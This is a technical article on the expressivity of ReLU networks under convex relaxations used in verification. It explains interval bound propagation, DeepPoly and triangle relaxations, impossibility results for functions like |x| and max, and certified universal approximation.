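# Expressivity limits of ReLU networks under convex relaxations

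## Background: networks, relaxations and what exact bounds mean

Neural network verification aims to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in a set. The set is usually infinite, so testing can only sample it. Most verifiers use convex relaxations, which replace each non-linear step of the network with a convex set that contains it. Bounding the output then becomes an easy optimisation problem, but the bounds may be wider than the true range. How much wider depends as much on the network as on the relaxation, and two networks that compute the same function can have quite different bounds. This raises the question of which functions can be computed by at least one network whose bounds are exact. Depending on the relaxation, the answer ranges from every function a network can compute to a class that excludes even the maximum of two numbers.

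### ReLU networks and piecewise linear functions

A ReLU network alternates affine maps with the function ReLU(v) = max(v, 0), which acts on each coordinate separately. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. A coordinate that passes through a ReLU is a neuron, and one round of ReLUs is a hidden layer. Many authors also allow skip connections, which carry a value past a layer unchanged.

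ReLU is linear on each side of 0, so a finite ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many polyhedral regions and is affine on each. It therefore computes a continuous piecewise linear function. Conversely, ReLU networks can exactly represent every continuous function with finitely many affine pieces. For example, a single neuron with a skip connection computes the maximum of two numbers, since max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

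How many hidden layers this takes in general was an open problem until recently. Every piecewise linear function of n variables is a signed sum of maxima of n + 1 affine functions, and a knockout tournament of pairwise maxima computes each of those in ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ layers. A well-known conjecture held that no network could do better. It fell first for the maximum of five numbers, and then Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need*, proved that two hidden layers always suffice, whatever the number of variables. (One layer is too few already for the maximum of three numbers.)

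The shallow networks can be very large, though. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) constructs one for the maximum of N numbers with 2^O(N log N) neurons in its second layer. The formula gives 5 neurons for three numbers, 314 for four and 9,702 for five. A chain of pairwise maxima with skip connections needs only two, three and four ReLUs in total. A network that equals a function at every input of its domain is an *encoding* of that function. Every function here has infinitely many encodings, and their sizes can differ by this much.

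### Robustness over a box

A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the highest. If each pixel of an image can change by at most ε, the possible images form a box, a set in which each coordinate ranges over its own interval. The classifier is robust on that box if the score of the right class minus the score of any other class is always positive. Since subtraction is affine, it can be added to the network as another step. The task is then to find the minimum of a one-output network over a box, or at least to show that the minimum is above zero. This is a standard task in the field's annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives an example instance consisting of a classifier of handwritten digits, one image, a threshold ε and a time limit.

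Computing the minimum exactly is hard in the worst case. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is coNP-hard already for one hidden layer and a single output, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for all such networks unless P = NP. Making the network thin does not help much either. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, study deep networks with a single input in [0, 1] and only four neurons per layer. Deciding whether some input violates a requirement is NP-complete even there, and certifying that none does is coNP-complete. (With one neuron per layer the problem is easy, because such a network computes a monotone function with few pieces.)

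Verifiers over-approximate by computing an interval that is guaranteed to contain the true range but may be wider. Suppose a property requires the output to be positive, and the true minimum is 0.2. A computed lower bound of 0.1 proves the property, while a bound of −0.1 leaves the question open. Tools that can settle every problem, given enough time, mostly run a relaxation inside branch and bound, a search that splits a problem into subproblems until the relaxation decides each one. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, works this way, as Ladner and colleagues describe.

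### The relaxations

If a neuron's input v lies in a known interval [l, u], its ReLU outputs v when l ≥ 0 and 0 when u ≤ 0. When l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares the common relaxations, which bound an unstable ReLU as follows.

| Relaxation | Lower bound on ReLU(v) | Upper bound on ReLU(v) | Area between the bounds on [−1, 1] |
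|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation (IBP) | 0 | u | 2 |
| DeepPoly-0 | 0 | u(v − l)/(u − l) | 1 |
| DeepPoly-1 | v | u(v − l)/(u − l) | 1 |
| Triangle | max(0, v) | u(v − l)/(u − l) | 1/2 |

**IBP** keeps two numbers per neuron and nothing else. For a ReLU with any input interval, stable or not, they are ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). For an affine layer Wv + b they are

W(l + u)/2 + b ± |W|(u − l)/2,

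where |W| is W with every entry made non-negative. Each coordinate of this is the best possible if the inputs really do range over the whole box independently. They usually don't, after the first layer, and IBP has no way to record that two neurons rise and fall together.

**DeepPoly** keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound per neuron. The expression u(v − l)/(u − l) is the chord of the ReLU's graph, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). To bound the output from above, DeepPoly writes it as a linear expression in the last layer's neurons, then replaces each neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if its coefficient is negative. The result is linear in the ReLUs' inputs, and hence in the neurons one layer back, so DeepPoly repeats this step until only the network's inputs remain. Setting each input to the top of its interval if its coefficient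 is positive, and to the bottom otherwise, then gives the maximum of the expression over the input box. In practice, DeepPoly chooses the slope of the lower line separately for each neuron. DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1 fix this slope at 0 and 1, respectively, for every neuron, which makes them easier to analyse.

**The triangle relaxation** keeps both lower lines. They and the upper line enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. This makes it the tightest *single-neuron* relaxation, one that treats each ReLU as a function of its own scalar input and ignores the rest of the layer. Because a neuron now has more than one lower bound, there is no single expression to substitute, and the bounds come from a linear program instead. The relaxation also needs an interval [l, u] for every hidden neuron,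 and finding the best one takes two more linear programs per neuron.

For a single unstable ReLU, the triangle lies inside both the DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1 sets. The DeepPoly-0 set lies inside the IBP rectangle, but neither the DeepPoly-1 set nor the IBP rectangle contains the other. On [−1, 1], for example, the DeepPoly-1 set contains the point (−1, −1), which IBP excludes because its output is negative. Baader and colleagues therefore call DeepPoly-0 and the triangle, but not DeepPoly-1, strictly more precise than IBP.

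**Multi-neuron relaxations** add constraints that link several neurons of a layer, or one neuron's output with several of the layer's inputs. On one ReLU in isolation they have nothing to add, since the triangle is already the hull. The gain comes from the shape of the set V over which the whole input vector v of the layer ranges. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, define a family M_k that computes the convex hull of all the layer's inputs together with k chosen outputs. For k = 1 this is

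conv{(v, ReLU(vᵢ)) : v ∈ V},

and it can already be much smaller than a triangle for neuron i, because V need not be a box. An older scheme, k-ReLU, groups up to k unstable neurons with only their own inputs; when a layer has a single unstable neuron it falls back to the triangle. At the far end sits P1, which takes the hull of the whole layer, all inputs and all outputs. It is the tightest *layerwise* relaxation, one whose constraints link only adjacent layers.

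Papers differ in what they call a single-neuron relaxation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) relates one output to several inputs of the layer and calls the result a tightened single-neuron relaxation. Under the classification above, it is multi-neuron because it goes beyond what any function of one scalar input allows.

### Exactness, and three questions that are easy to confuse

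A relaxation is *exact* for a network if its lower and upper bounds equal the network's true minimum and maximum on every box in the domain. Baader and colleagues call this "precise". A function is *expressible* under a relaxation if the relaxation is exact for at least one finite encoding of the function, of any size.

The function that is 0 everywhere shows why both words are necessary. One network that encodes it is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where two separate neurons, c and d, both receive x. Mao and colleagues use this network on [−1, 1] as a toy example, and every relaxation of it can be worked out by hand.

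Under IBP, c and d each lie in [0, 1], so c − d lies in [−1, 1]. DeepPoly does no better. For an upper bound it takes the chord (x + 1)/2 for c and the lower line for d. With slope 0 this gives (x + 1)/2, which reaches 1 at x = 1; with slope 1 it gives (x + 1)/2 − x = (1 − x)/2, which reaches 1 at x = −1. The lower bounds mirror these, so both variants return [−1, 1], although the sets they use have half the area of IBP's. The triangle relaxation can use both lower lines together:

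c − d ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x).

The right-hand side is a tent function that is 0 at both ends of the interval and 1/2 at x = 0, so the bounds are [−1/2, 1/2]. A relaxation that treats the two neurons jointly gives the bound 0, because their outputs satisfy the linear equation c = d at every x, and a linear equation that holds on a set also holds on its convex hull.

On the box [2, 3] both neurons are stable, so DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation replace c and d by x and get 0. IBP still computes [2, 3] − [2, 3] = [−1, 1], so it loses information even where the network is linear.

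The difficulty comes from how the network encodes the zero function. A network that outputs the constant 0 without any ReLU has exact bounds under every relaxation in the table, so the function is expressible under all of them.

Exactness raises three questions. The first is whether a relaxation is exact for a particular network, which concerns a verifier because it has to take the network it gets. The second is whether a function has *any* encoding for which the relaxation is exact, which concerns someone free to choose the network, by design or by training. The third is whether every function in some class, such as the monotone or convex functions, has such an encoding. A relaxation can be inexact on one network and exact on another that encodes the same function, as the zero function shows. If a function has no exact encoding at all, the answer to the third question is no for every class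 that contains it. The proof by Baader and colleagues that no encoding of max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds matters because this simple function is both convex and monotone.

### Why every box

The definition of exactness covers all boxes in the domain, even though a verifier handles only one at a time, because the boxes are not known when somebody builds the network. Each image and each ε gives a different box, and a search that splits the input produces smaller ones. In impossibility results, the specification on which the analysis fails can therefore depend on the network. For example, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for any network classifying just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

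There is a more basic reason. For one fixed box the question is trivial. Suppose f is any ReLU network and its true range on a box B is [L, U]. Clamp the output to that range with two more ReLUs:

g(x) = U − ReLU(U − (L + ReLU(f(x) − L))).

On B this changes nothing. There f(x) − L ≥ 0, so the inner ReLU passes it on and the inner bracket is f(x); then U − f(x) ≥ 0, so the outer ReLU passes that on as well, and g(x) = f(x). The bounds do change. Let IBP's bounds for f on B be [p, q], as loose as you like, with p ≤ L and q ≥ U. Then IBP computes:

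- for f − L, the interval [p − L, q − L];
- after the inner ReLU, [0, q − L];
- after adding L, [L, q];
- after subtracting from U, [U − q, U − L];
- after the outer ReLU, [0, U − L];
- after subtracting from U again, [L, U].

The result is exact for any piecewise linear function, even under the coarsest relaxation. But it is useless, because finding L and U already solves the verification problem on B.

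On a smaller box inside B, let the true range of f be [L′, U′] and let IBP's bounds for f be [p′, q′]. The same six steps give [max(p′, L), min(q′, U)], so the clamp only removes the part of [p′, q′] that lies outside [L, U]. If L′ is larger than L, as it typically is, the new lower bound equals L′ only when p′ already did, and likewise at the upper end.

For example, the network f(x) = x + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with the first x on a skip connection, computes f(x) = x. On [−1, 1], IBP gives [−2, 2], and clamping to the true range corrects this to [−1, 1]. On [0, 1/2], the true range is [0, 1/2], but IBP gives [0, 1/2] + [0, 1/2] − [0, 1/2] = [−1/2, 1]. The clamp doesn't change this interval because it lies inside [−1, 1]. A second clamp at 0 and 1/2 would make the bounds exact on this box but change the function, since the output at x = 1 would become 1/2.

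Mao and colleagues prove that for any network f and any single convex polytope X, there is a network equal to f on X for which P1 gives the exact minimum and maximum over X. Read literally, the theorem lets this network depend on X, and in that case the clamp achieves the same under IBP. Any difference between joint relaxations and intervals must therefore appear when one encoding has to work for many input sets.

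### The convex relaxation barrier

The phrase "convex relaxation barrier" comes from Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Many fast verifiers already existed, some derived from linear bounds on the ReLU and others from the dual optimisation problem, each slightly tighter than the last. Salman and colleagues put them into one framework and proved that the primal and dual approaches have the same limit, which is the bound given by the best single-neuron relaxation. They call this the optimal "layer-wise" relaxation, and for ReLU networks it is the triangle relaxation. If the existing methods were loose only because they didn't solve the relaxation to optimality, then doing so should have closed most of the gap.

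Salman and colleagues found that even the optimal triangle relaxation leaves a large gap to exact verification. They solved the linear programs for every hidden neuron on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and was trained to classify handwritten digits on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool it. At ε = 0.1, a mixed-integer solver showed that some perturbation could cause errors on between 16.25% and 34.37% of test images. The solver is exact if it finishes, but it had an hour per problem and often ran out of time. The fast greedy method could only certify that the share was at most 71.34%. The optimal triangle relaxation lowered this to 61.59%, still far above the solver's upper bound of 34.37%. The experiments also measured the largest perturbation that provably does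 no harm. For normally and adversarially trained digit classifiers, the upper limits found by an attack were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified values.

The gaps depended heavily on training. For a network of the same shape, trained at the same ε to have good bounds under a relaxation, the exact figure was 14.45%, and the triangle relaxation certified 17.24%. Salman and colleagues say the barrier is "not necessarily problematic" for training, since a training method might still find networks on which the relaxation is accurate.

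The gap between relaxed and exact bounds is measured on particular networks with the weights that training produced, and a network with a small gap computes a different function from one with a large gap. A trained classifier may have loose bounds only because of how its weights encode the function, as with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), in which case other weights would give the same function tight bounds. Or the function may have no encoding with tight bounds. Computing on the original weights cannot distinguish these cases, and the difference matters for explaining why networks trained for certification are less accurate than ordinary ones.

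## Interval bounds: exact for monotone functions of one variable, impossible for the absolute value

A piecewise linear function of one variable has an encoding with exact interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds if and only if it is monotone. Baader and colleagues construct the encodings for monotone functions, and Mirman and colleagues prove that non-monotone functions, the simplest of which is |x|, have none.

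### Monotone functions as sums of steps

IBP is exact for any chain of shifts, scalings and ReLUs applied to a single number, because each operation is monotone and so maps the endpoints of its input interval to the endpoints of the true output interval. It can lose precision when a network adds two quantities that depend on the same input, because it treats them as independent.

This suggests building functions from long chains with as little addition as possible. The basic piece is a step that is 0 up to x₀, rises linearly to a height b at x₁, and stays at b from there on:

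s(x) = b − ReLU(b − (b/(x₁ − x₀)) ReLU(x − x₀)).

The step s is the clamp from the previous section, applied to the input. The inner ReLU keeps the step flat to the left of x₀, and the outer ReLU keeps it flat to the right of x₁. Since the step is a chain, its IBP bounds on [l, u] are s(l) and s(u), which are the true minimum and maximum.

Take the step from 0 to 1 between x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 1, which is 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). On [0, 2], IBP computes:

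- for the inner ReLU, [0, 2];
- after subtracting from 1, [−1, 1];
- after the outer ReLU, [0, 1];
- after subtracting from 1 again, [0, 1].

The same function has a more obvious encoding with one hidden layer, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Here IBP gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range. Reaching the lower bound −1 would require ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(x − 1) = 1, so x would have to be both at most 0 and equal to 2.

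No choice of weights makes a single hidden layer exact for this step on a domain such as [−1, 2]. The output of such a network is a constant plus a sum of terms m·ReLU(nx + c), each of which is monotone. The width of the IBP interval is the sum of the widths of the terms. It equals s(u) − s(l) only if every term is non-decreasing, because a falling term adds to the width but subtracts from s(u) − s(l). The step is flat to the left of 0, and non-decreasing terms can't cancel each other's slopes, so every term must be flat there too. A term that is flat there but not constant must start rising further to the right and keep rising to the end of the domain. But the step is flat again to the right of 1, so there can be no such terms. A second ReLU lets the step stop rising without any cancellation.

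Baader and colleagues add up such steps to get any non-decreasing piecewise linear function f of one variable. Let f change slope only at points between x₀ and xₙ, the ends of its domain, and call all these points x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ. For each piece, take a step sᵢ that rises from 0 to f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ) between xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁. Then

f(x) = f(x₀) + s₀(x) + … + sₙ₋₁(x),

because at any x, the steps to the left have finished, those to the right haven't begun, and the current one supplies the rest. This sum does involve addition, but a harmless kind. Every step has its lowest value on [l, u] at the same input, l, and its highest at u. Adding the lower bounds therefore gives exactly f(l), and adding the upper bounds gives f(u). For a non-increasing function, the same construction works on −f.

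For example, let f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1, f(2) = 1 and f(3) = 3, with straight lines in between. The slopes are 1, 0 and 2, so f is neither convex nor concave. The flat piece needs no step. On [1/2, 5/2], the step between 0 and 1 has IBP bounds [1/2, 1], and the step between 2 and 3 has [0, 1]. These bounds sum to [1/2, 2], which is the exact range of f, since f(1/2) = 1/2 and f(5/2) = 2. The network uses two ReLUs for each sloping piece, in two hidden layers.

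### The absolute value

The natural encoding of |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1] both ReLUs range over [0, 1], so IBP gives [0, 2], while the true range is [0, 1]. Reaching the upper bound of 2 would require x = 1 for one neuron and x = −1 for the other. The triangle relaxation is already exact for this network, because its upper bounds on the two neurons are linear in x and the x terms cancel. The IBP interval's width of 2 equals the total variation of |x| on [−1, 1], since |x| falls by 1 and then rises by 1. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) proves that an enclosure computed from a difference of two monotone functions can never be narrower than the total variation.

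As before, a clamp repairs the bounds for only one box. For inputs in [−1, 1],

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

also equals |x|, and its IBP bounds on [−1, 1] are exact, but on [−1/2, 1/2] the upper bound is still 1 instead of 1/2. One could go on adding layers to repair smaller boxes. Mirman and colleagues prove that no finite network repairs them all.

The theorem applies to every feed-forward ReLU network f, with any number of inputs, layers and skip connections. Suppose f takes the same value y at every point of a non-empty compact set N of inputs, and let H be the smallest box that contains N. Then some box M strictly inside H has an IBP output that contains y. "Strictly inside" means that M contains neither endpoint of H in any coordinate where H has positive width, and that M and H are the same single point in the other coordinates.

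For |x|, take y = 1 and N = {−1, 1}, so that H = [−1, 1]. The theorem gives an interval M = [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1. On M the true maximum of |x| is below 1, but IBP's output interval contains 1, so IBP is not exact there. Every encoding of |x| has such an interval, though M can differ between encodings.

### Why the theorem holds

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows the mechanism. Its two neurons output (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. Both pairs add up to 1, and so does their midpoint (1/2, 1/2), because addition is linear. The network never produces this midpoint, since at least one neuron is 0 for every x. But IBP treats the two neurons as independent, so the possible pairs fill a square.

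To finish, we need a smaller input interval for which IBP's square contains (1/2, 1/2). The interval [−1/2, 1/2] works because both neurons then have bounds [0, 1/2]. The output interval is therefore [0, 1], which contains 1.

The general proof splits a network into elementary operations, such as copying a value, multiplying by a constant, adding two values and applying a ReLU, and uses induction. If f sends two different inputs to the same output, some operation must turn different values into equal ones. Addition can do this when two pairs have the same sum, and their midpoint then has that sum too. A ReLU can do it by sending two non-positive numbers, and therefore their midpoint, to 0. The midpoint is strictly inside the smallest box around the two values, which leaves some room to shrink that box.

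A lemma then shows that this leaves room at the input too. Let X be a set of inputs to some part of the network, and let B be any box strictly inside the smallest box around that part's true outputs on X. Then some box strictly inside the smallest box around X has an IBP output that contains B. Applying the lemma to the operations before the merge gives M. IBP's output never loses points when its input box grows, so the output of the later operations still contains y.

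The argument requires a monotone activation function. Mirman and colleagues note that it extends to other bounded monotone activations but not to non-monotone ones such as the absolute value. A network with |·| as an activation can compute |x| with a single neuron, and its interval bounds are exact. In their preliminary experiments, though, replacing ReLU with functions like |·| made neither training nor certification easier.

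### Flat pieces and the boundary in one variable

The theorem also applies to the step from 0 to 1, because the step equals 1 at every x ≥ 1. With N = {1, 2}, some box strictly between 1 and 2 must have 1 in its IBP output. This is consistent with exactness, because the step equals 1 on that entire box. The theorem conflicts with exactness only if f takes the value y at the points of N and nowhere strictly inside the box around them.

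Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022), in *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*, the journal version of the same work, summarise the result as showing that interval analysis can't be precise everywhere for non-invertible functions. Taken literally, this would exclude the step function, which is not invertible but has exact bounds. In one variable, IBP cannot give exact bounds for a function that both increases and decreases.

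A continuous function f of one variable that isn't monotone either rises to a peak and then falls, or falls to a valley and then rises, somewhere in its domain. In the case of a peak, choose a height y below the peak but above the value of f at some point on each side. Let p be the last input before the peak at which f equals y, and q the first such input after it. Strictly between p and q, f stays above y, so on the box M from the theorem the true minimum is above y while the IBP interval contains y. A valley works the same way. The construction from steps covers the monotone functions, so every continuous function of one variable falls under either the positive or the negative result.

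With two variables, monotonicity no longer guarantees that some ReLU network computes the function with exact IBP bounds. The function max(x, y) is non-decreasing in both arguments. It equals 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the smallest box containing these points is the unit square, but the function is below 1 everywhere strictly inside the square. By the same theorem, no ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has exact IBP bounds on every box.

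### Three points that no network provably classifies

A classifier only needs bounds with the correct sign, not exact bounds. Mirman and colleagues show that even this can be impossible if the requirement is strict enough. Let the data be points x₁, …, xₙ with labels −1 or 1, and let δ be half the smallest distance between two points. A network f is a *completely* robust classifier if, for every radius ε < δ, f has the sign of the label on the whole box of radius ε around each point. It is completely *provably* robust if the IBP output for each of these boxes also lies entirely on the label's side of 0.

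The dataset has the points −2, 0 and 2 with labels −1, 1 and −1, so δ = 1. A completely robust classifier f is negative on (−3, −1), positive on (−1, 1) and negative on (1, 3). By continuity, f is 0 at −1 and 1. The theorem, with y = 0 and N = {−1, 1}, then gives an interval [a, b] strictly inside [−1, 1] whose IBP output contains 0. Let ε be the larger of |a| and |b|. Then ε < 1, and the box [−ε, ε] contains [a, b], so its IBP output also contains 0. IBP therefore can't prove that f is positive on this box, even though f is positive there. The proof works for ReLU networks of any size and shape.

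The task is easy if the robustness need not be provable. The function 1 − |x| has the right sign everywhere, and one hidden layer computes it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On [−ε, ε], IBP gives [1 − 2ε, 1], so it proves robustness around 0 for radii below 1/2 but not for radii between 1/2 and 1. More generally, Mirman and colleagues construct a completely robust classifier with one hidden layer for any finite set of distinct labelled points on the line by adding one tent-shaped function per point, of height 1 or −1 according to the label.

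The word "completely" carries most of the weight. It requires every radius up to the one at which neighbouring boxes touch, which leaves the classifier no room to change sign. Any gap, however small, removes the obstacle. Fix a radius r < 1 and let

f(x) = −1 + s₁(x) − s₂(x),

where s₁ is a step of height 2 that rises between −2 + r and −r, and s₂ is a step of height 2 that rises between r and 2 − r. On each of the three boxes of radius r, both steps are flat, and IBP computes them exactly. The bounds for f are therefore the single numbers −1, 1 and −1. Four ReLUs are enough to prove robustness at radius 0.99. The price is a slope of 1/(1 − r), which is 100 in this case and grows without limit as r approaches 1.

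The theorem about |x| has a similar limitation. It places M strictly inside [−1, 1] but gives no bound on how far inside, so the error it guarantees may be tiny. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, had already proved that for every continuous function some network has IBP bounds arbitrarily close to the true range. Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation of why provably robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. The three-point theorem is too weak to support this on its own, because reducing the radius by just 1% makes the problem solvable.

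The impossibility also depends on the inputs being real numbers. If all inputs are multiples of 1/100, the largest radius below 1 is 0.99, and the four-ReLU network meets the requirement completely. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove a much more general version for the rounded arithmetic that computers use. They show that for any function on [−1, 1]^d, rounded to floating-point numbers, some floating-point ReLU network computes it exactly and has interval bounds equal to the true minimum and maximum on every box in that domain. This includes the rounded |x|. There are only finitely many floating-point inputs, and so only finitely many boxes, whereas with real inputs there is always a box still closer to the edge. The result holds even for networks whose activation function is the identity, because rounding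 errors make them nonlinear. In exact arithmetic such networks could compute only affine functions.

### How imprecision accumulates in one hidden layer

Mirman and colleagues prove a limit for networks with one hidden layer that holds even when the boxes do not touch. The data are k points at 2, 4, 6, …, 2k with alternating labels −1, 1, −1, …. A network f provably classifies them at radius a if f equals the label at each point and its IBP output has the right sign on the box of radius a around that point. For any a in (0, 1], no ReLU network with one hidden layer can do this for ⌈2/a⌉ + 5 or more points, which is 9 points at radius 1/2 and 25 at radius 0.1.

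The reason is that a ReLU, once switched on, stays on. Write the network as

f(x) = d + Σ mᵢ ReLU(nᵢx + cᵢ).

When x passes the point where neuron i switches on or off, the slope of f changes by mᵢ|nᵢ|. A zigzag needs a change of slope at every turn, and the neurons that produce it remain active all the way to one end of the line. There they largely cancel each other in f, but IBP adds up their widths. Mirman and colleagues track the sum of |mᵢnᵢ| over the active neurons in a proof by induction. A direct count gives the same limit:

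1. Suppose p of the points have label 1. Around each of them except the first and the last, f rises from −1 to 1 and falls back to −1, over a distance of 2 each way. Its slope is at least 1 somewhere on the way up and at most −1 somewhere on the way down.
2. In between, neurons with negative mᵢ must lower the slope by at least 2. Over all p − 2 of these peaks, their values of |mᵢnᵢ| add up to at least 2(p − 2).
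3. Each of these neurons is active either everywhere to the right of its switching point or everywhere to the left. One of the two groups accounts for at least half of the total, p − 2. Suppose it is the group active to the right.
4. All the neurons in this group are active at c, the last point with label 1, and beyond it. Between c and c + a, their terms fall by at least a(p − 2) in total.
5. Other terms may rise enough to keep f positive. But IBP takes the lowest value of each term separately, so it combines the rising terms at c with the falling terms at c + a. Its lower bound is at most f(c) − a(p − 2) = 1 − a(p − 2).

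If the group active to the left is larger, the same argument works at the first point with label 1. In both cases, a proof requires a(p − 2) < 1. This condition fails for ⌈2/a⌉ + 5 alternating points, because at least 1/a + 2 of them have label 1, so a(p − 2) ≥ 1. For example, with nine points and a = 1/2, the points with label 1 are 4, 8, 12 and 16, and some box around 4 or 16 has a lower bound of at most 1 − (1/2)·2 = 0.

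A second hidden layer removes this limit. For any a < 1 and any number of alternating points, the network can add a step of height 2 in each gap between neighbouring boxes where the label goes up, and subtract one where it goes down. Every step is flat on every box, so IBP returns exactly the label. The nine points need eight steps, or 16 ReLUs. The inner ReLU of a finished step keeps growing with x, and has as wide an interval on a box as a neuron in the one-layer network. But the outer ReLU's input is then non-positive on the whole box, so its output interval is the single value 0.

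## Interval bounds up to a small error: universal approximation and its cost

No ReLU network that computes |x| has exact IBP bounds on every box, but some ReLU networks have bounds arbitrarily close to the true minimum and maximum of |x| on every box. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader and colleagues prove this for every continuous function f on a compact (closed and bounded) domain, with any number of inputs. For every error e > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP lower and upper bounds on every box in the domain are within e of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. When the boxes are single points, this reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, which guarantees a network whose output is within e of f everywhere on the domain.

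### Cutting |x| into levels

Clamping ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) at 1 makes its IBP bounds exact on [−1, 1] but not on smaller boxes. Clamping at many heights fixes this.

Cut the range [0, 1] into N levels of height h = 1/N. For the level between kh and (k + 1)h, let

sₖ(x) = h − ReLU(h − ReLU(x − kh)),

which is the step that rises from 0 to h across that level, and let

fₖ(x) = h − ReLU(h − sₖ(x) − sₖ(−x)).

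This fₖ is the part of |x| inside the level. It is 0 while |x| is below the level, rises with |x| inside it, and stays at h above it. On [−1, 1] the parts add up to |x|, and each takes five ReLUs. With four levels, IBP gives:

| Box | Upper bounds of the four levels | IBP output | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [−3/4, 3/8] | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | [0, 3/4] | [0, 3/4] |
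| [−1/2, 1/2] | 1/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | [0, 1/2] | [0, 1/2] |
| [−3/8, 3/8] | 1/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | [0, 1/2] | [0, 3/8] |

Only the last row is inexact. Both ends of that box stop halfway up the second level, so each of the two steps reaches 1/8, and IBP adds them to get 1/4. The clamp removes the double counting in the level below, and the levels above add nothing. An error can therefore arise only in a level where both ends of the box stop, and it is at most h/2. With 100 levels and 500 ReLUs, the error stays below 0.006 on every box.

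### Bumps for functions of several variables

For a general function f, Baader and colleagues divide its range into levels of height e/2 and build one network per level. On any box, each network's IBP output lies within [0, 1]. The output is exactly 1 if f stays at least e/2 above the top of the level on that box, and exactly 0 if f stays at least e/2 below the bottom. The full network n is the minimum of f plus e/2 times the sum of these networks. Since levels well below the true minimum on a box contribute exactly 1 to the sum and levels well above the true maximum contribute exactly 0, only about two levels at each end of the range can loosen the bounds, so each bound is off by at most e.

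Each level's network uses a grid over the domain, fine enough that f changes by at most e/2 within one grid spacing. For every grid box on which f is above the level, the network includes a *bump*, a function that equals 1 on the box and falls to 0 before the next grid points. The network sums the bumps and clamps the result at 1.

Every grid box needs its own bump, not just the smallest cells. Suppose f is above the level on all of [0, 1], and the grid has the cells [0, 1/2] and [1/2, 1]. On the input box [1/4, 3/4], the bump for each cell ranges from 0 to 1. IBP adds these ranges to get [0, 2], and the clamp reduces this to [0, 1], even though f is above the level on the whole input box. A bump for all of [0, 1] returns exactly 1 on this input box. Pointwise approximation doesn't need the larger boxes, because a single point always lies in some cell.

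A bump must also be exact under IBP, both on its own box and away from it. Each side of the box has a function that is 1 on the inner side and falls steeply outside, and the bump is the minimum of these 2m functions for m inputs, with a final ReLU to remove negative values. The minimum of two numbers comes from four ReLUs:

min(x, y) = ½(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)).

IBP can overestimate the minimum. If one argument is at most d and the other at most 1, its upper bound may be as high as (1 + d)/2 instead of d. Baader and colleagues compensate by making the sides of the bump steeper. With two inputs, there are four side functions and two rounds of pairwise minima. Outside the bump, at least one side function is at most −7, so the upper bound is at most −3 after the first round and −1 after the second. The final ReLU turns this into exactly 0. A loose bound on the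 minimum is enough because the bounds on the bump only need to be exact where it is flat.

### How large the network gets

Baader and colleagues leave the size of the network to future work, but we can count the bumps their construction may need. Let f map [0, 1]^m to [0, 1] and be 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm. For e = 1/2, the grid needs four cells per side, so each coordinate has 15 intervals with end points on the grid, including single points. That makes 225 grid boxes for two inputs and about 577 billion for ten, and each of the four levels may need a bump for any of these boxes. Halving e doubles the number of levels and raises the number of intervals per coordinate from 15 to 45, which for ten inputs multiplies the number of boxes by 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

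This count is a poor estimate of the size of the smallest sufficient network. For example, the average of m inputs is affine, so a network with no ReLUs has exact IBP bounds for it. The construction still produces exponentially many bumps for it, even without those whose boxes lie inside larger ones, because the region where the average exceeds a given level has exponentially many corners on the grid.

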